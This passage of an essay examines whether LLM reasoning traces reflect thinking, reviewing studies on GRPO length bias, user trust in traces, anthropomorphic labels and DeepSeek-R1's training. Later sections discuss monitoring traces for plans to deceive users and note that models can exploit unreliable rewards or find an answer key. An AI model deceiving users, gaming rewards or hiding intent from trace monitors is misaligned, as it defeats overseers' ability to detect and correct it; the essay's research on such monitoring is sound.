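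Liu and colleagues corrected the formula and compared the two versions on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both, responses at first became longer as rewards increased. After rewards levelled off, responses kept growing with the original formula but grew less with the corrected one. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter with the corrected formula, and accuracy did not suffer.

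The correction also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the division by length. That removal probably still caused much of it, given the derivation and the shorter wrong answers.

Even after the correction, responses grew somewhat longer as the model improved. This is compatible with the model learning to use more steps, but models can learn without producing longer traces, and longer traces don't reliably indicate learning. Shin and colleagues' map model became more accurate through reinforcement learning while its traces stayed short. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model's accuracy and response length rose together under the original formula, which could easily have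 been mistaken for long reasoning emerging through training. The corrected formula prevented much of the increase in length.

Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero, which is hundreds of times larger than their Qwen model, so it is unknown how much of its growth in trace length came from the formula. Separate curves for right and wrong answers would be more informative than DeepSeek's single average, because the bias should appear mainly in the wrong ones.

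## Do the labels do harm?

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to humanlike labels because they expect words like "thinking" to make users accept wrong answers and lead researchers into unproductive work. Either effect would be a reason to change the vocabulary, even if some traces did record real reasoning.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect users. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges, along with R1's answers, four of which were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or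 wrong.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's raw trace, the third a summary of the trace, the fourth an explanation of why the answer was right, and the fifth arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
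|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Answer and summary of trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Answer and explanation in its favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points compared with seeing the answer alone, and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. They also don't support the claim, for which Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study in their position paper, that people accept more wrong answers when they see traces or summaries.

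The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw only answers. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

The position paper is mainly concerned about people who can't check an answer themselves. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, those with a trace judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those with only the answer. The study was small, so this is only weak evidence that traces help such people, but it gives no sign that traces harm them.

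Participants' opinions of the texts are more worrying. After judging each answer, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations. But DeepSeek V3 had written those explanations from the question and the answer alone, so they couldn't have described how R1 reached the answer.

Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, compared with 36% of those whose traces they called unhelpful. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at judging answers. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

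The general worry that explanations can mislead people is reasonable, even though Palod and colleagues' experiment didn't confirm it for raw traces. They cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

### What readers make of a trace

Raw traces may be too tiring to persuade many people. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed four groups of 25 people the same five questions and answers about events that overlapped in time. Each group rated a different set of accompanying texts on a scale of 1 to 5.

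| Text | Helped explain the model's conclusion | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.31 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.53 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Correct trace written by a program | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on each kind of text. Three of the four gave their most accurate answers after training on R1's traces. People liked the program's traces best, but these were worse training material than the summaries and explanations. Bhambri and colleagues see this as a reason to give users separate explanations.

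The mismatch is a good reason not to assume that the best text for training is also best for users, but it doesn't show that a trace helps a model *because* it is hard to read. R1's traces were much longer and more detailed than the program's, which only named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. The "faithfulness" ratings are also easy to misread. The researchers asked readers whether the text had gaps and agreed with the facts in the passage, and readers had no way to judge whether it described the model's computation.

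A trace can be easy to follow and still mislead readers about which sentences influenced which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces that R1 and Qwen3-32B had generated for school word problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then had to pick the cause from four earlier sentences.

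Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither experience with AI nor extra time made a significant difference. They did better on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

One question shows why the test was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the sentence it depends on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though a reader might expect an earlier sentence that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. It presumably didn't need the earlier mention of 60 metres, because the question also gave the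 distance.

The test therefore measures whether people can predict how a deletion changes the next sentence, even though that change may not affect the calculation or the answer. It also leaves out cases where two sentences contain the same fact and the model can use either. Levy and colleagues' result gives strong reason not to treat a trace as a causal account, but it doesn't show whether such misreadings lead to bad decisions.

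### The text or its name?

These studies tested how people understood a text or how seeing it affected them, but none tested the effect of what the text was called. Researchers could test this by showing every participant the same answer and trace, but calling the trace "the model's thinking" for half of them and "intermediate tokens" for the rest. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

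The closest study concerns product descriptions. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, randomly assigned 954 people to read either humanlike or neutral descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, the humanlike descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the systems. The type of product and the kind of humanlike language seemed to matter more.

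This is evidence against a large effect of vocabulary in general. A label on a trace could still have more influence, since it guides how people interpret a long text that might otherwise baffle them.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, give a reason why a label might have little effect by itself. They argue that humanlike language lets people see a system as something that could judge or decide for them. But people don't defer to everyone who can think. Few patients, for example, would let a stranger calculate their dose of medicine. To defer to a system, users must also believe that it knows more than they do, and Lack and colleagues trace that belief partly to decades of claims that AI rivals human experts. They argue for this explanation without testing it in an experiment, but it fits the finding about product descriptions.

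The style of a text can also suggest thinking, whatever the text is called. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), whose title gives its main finding, used a model to condense Gemini's reasoning into a first-person narrative, with instructions to write "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". Participants may have responded to the reasons, the voice or both. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied both the correctness and the tone of the displayed reasoning, which can help separate these effects.

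If persuasive text causes most of the harm, renaming it will prevent little of that harm. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can still mislead a user when it appears under the heading "intermediate tokens".

### Useful shorthand

Defenders of the usual words can reply that new fields have to borrow vocabulary. People have talked about computer "memory" for decades without thinking that computers remember the way humans do. Lack and colleagues accept that such borrowing is generally reasonable, but they call it "useful, but never neutral" because words carry assumptions. Even Kambhampati's group uses "reasoning traces" in the titles of its papers and as the name of a condition in its trust experiment, presumably because readers know what it means.

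That defence works best among specialists. Someone who sees "thinking" or "reflecting" in a chatbot gets no definition and may never have heard of the dispute, so the same word could be harmless in a research paper and misleading in a product.

The labels may also affect specialists without their noticing. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike terms were common and becoming more so. They consider the terms often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them may limit which ideas researchers try. Such assumptions include that models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are the right tests for models.

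The growth of a humanlike vocabulary doesn't show that it has held research back. The metaphor of thought didn't stop Coconut's inventors from replacing words with vectors, and they still called the result a "chain of continuous thought". Humanlike terms have also led to good experiments. Gandhi and colleagues looked for backtracking in models because people do it, and found that examples of backtracking greatly improved what Llama learned.

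DeepSeek's "thinking time" is a better example of a misleading term, since R1-Zero's responses may have grown longer partly because of the training formula. But Liu and colleagues pointed this out about two months later, so the label didn't mislead the field for long.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues agree that metaphors steer research, but they propose a better metaphor, calling the tokens "state." They think "chain of thought" correctly conveys that the tokens come in sequence but wrongly suggests that the text contains the whole process. Unlike a purely neutral name, "state" raises the question of how a model encodes and decodes the tokens.

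### Did readability make R1 less accurate?

Kambhampati's group cites R1 as an example of how expecting intermediate tokens to look humanlike can do harm. According to the position paper, DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on carefully chosen English traces and its accuracy got worse. In fact, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero. R1's training began with fine-tuning on thousands of conversational traces, followed by reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage, in percent.

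| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after its first fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |

The group's claim fits the mathematics and science scores of an early version of R1. DeepSeek attributed the lower scores to the small number of examples. That version also hadn't had reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps. The finished R1 did better than R1-Zero on AIME, MATH-500 and programming, and worse on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA-Diamond. Since its training also covered writing, general questions and user preferences, we can't tell from the scores whether readable traces caused the gains or the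 losses.

DeepSeek's trial of the language reward is a cleaner test. The reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would score 0.9 if the target language were English. The trial used a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in the model's coding scores because people prefer readable traces.

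Fluent nonsense in English would earn the full reward, so the trial measured how much performance the model lost by keeping to one language, not by making sense. Together with the scores for the finished R1, the result suggests that any loss from readability was small or specific to certain tasks. Kambhampati's group has a stronger argument when it points out that DeepSeek didn't measure whether the more readable traces were also more valid.

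### Reading traces for safety

Readability matters most to people who want to monitor traces for signs that a model is about to do something harmful or dishonest. Tomek Korbak and colleagues made the best-known case for such monitoring in a July 2025 paper, calling it "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in the title. Kambhampati and colleagues, who describe the paper as an appeal to leading developers to keep traces interpretable enough to monitor, would rather have a third party verify the model's solutions and decisions.

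Both sides think traces could become less readable. Korbak and colleagues see this as a reason to protect readability, while Kambhampati's group sees it as a reason to rely on something else.

A monitor can be useful even if traces are often incomplete. If a trace contains a plan to mislead the user, investigators have good reason to check what the model did, even before anyone has shown that the passage caused its behaviour. A trace without such a plan is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because traces often omit things that influenced the model. A monitor that flags 60 out of 100 cases of misconduct would be a poor sole safeguard for a hospital, but it would be worth having if no other check would have caught those 60.

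The group's case against depending on traces is therefore stronger than its case against keeping them readable. If developers train traces for performance alone, as the group recommends, they may lose these warnings. Evidence from R1 suggests they might not gain much accuracy in return, though nobody has measured this trade-off in the largest current models.

### When nobody can check the answer

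Checking the answer is the better method wherever a reliable check exists, but many answers have none. DeepSeek's researchers write that a reliable automatic reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model can learn to exploit an unreliable one. For those tasks they relied on examples from human annotators and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Advice about a career or a medical treatment is even harder to check, because the result may take years to appear and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

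Lack and colleagues compare this with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. An owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by checking it against the actual time. Someone who asks a chatbot a single legal question gets no such feedback, and may judge the answer by how well the model explains it.

A check on the final answer can also miss problems in how the model reached it. A program may pass every test and still contain a flaw the tests don't cover, and a model may get the right answer by finding the answer key. An agent can also do damage before it gives an answer. Kambhampati's group proposes checking an agent's tool calls while it works, using LLM-Process-Modulo, an extension of the group's earlier design. This should work well for clear rules, such as a ban on deleting certain files. It is less useful for judging whether an email the agent is about to send is misleading.

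Palod and colleagues suggest showing users the arguments on both sides when nobody can verify an answer. Participants who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 54.2% for those who saw only the answer. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw both sides judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as those who saw R1's raw trace.
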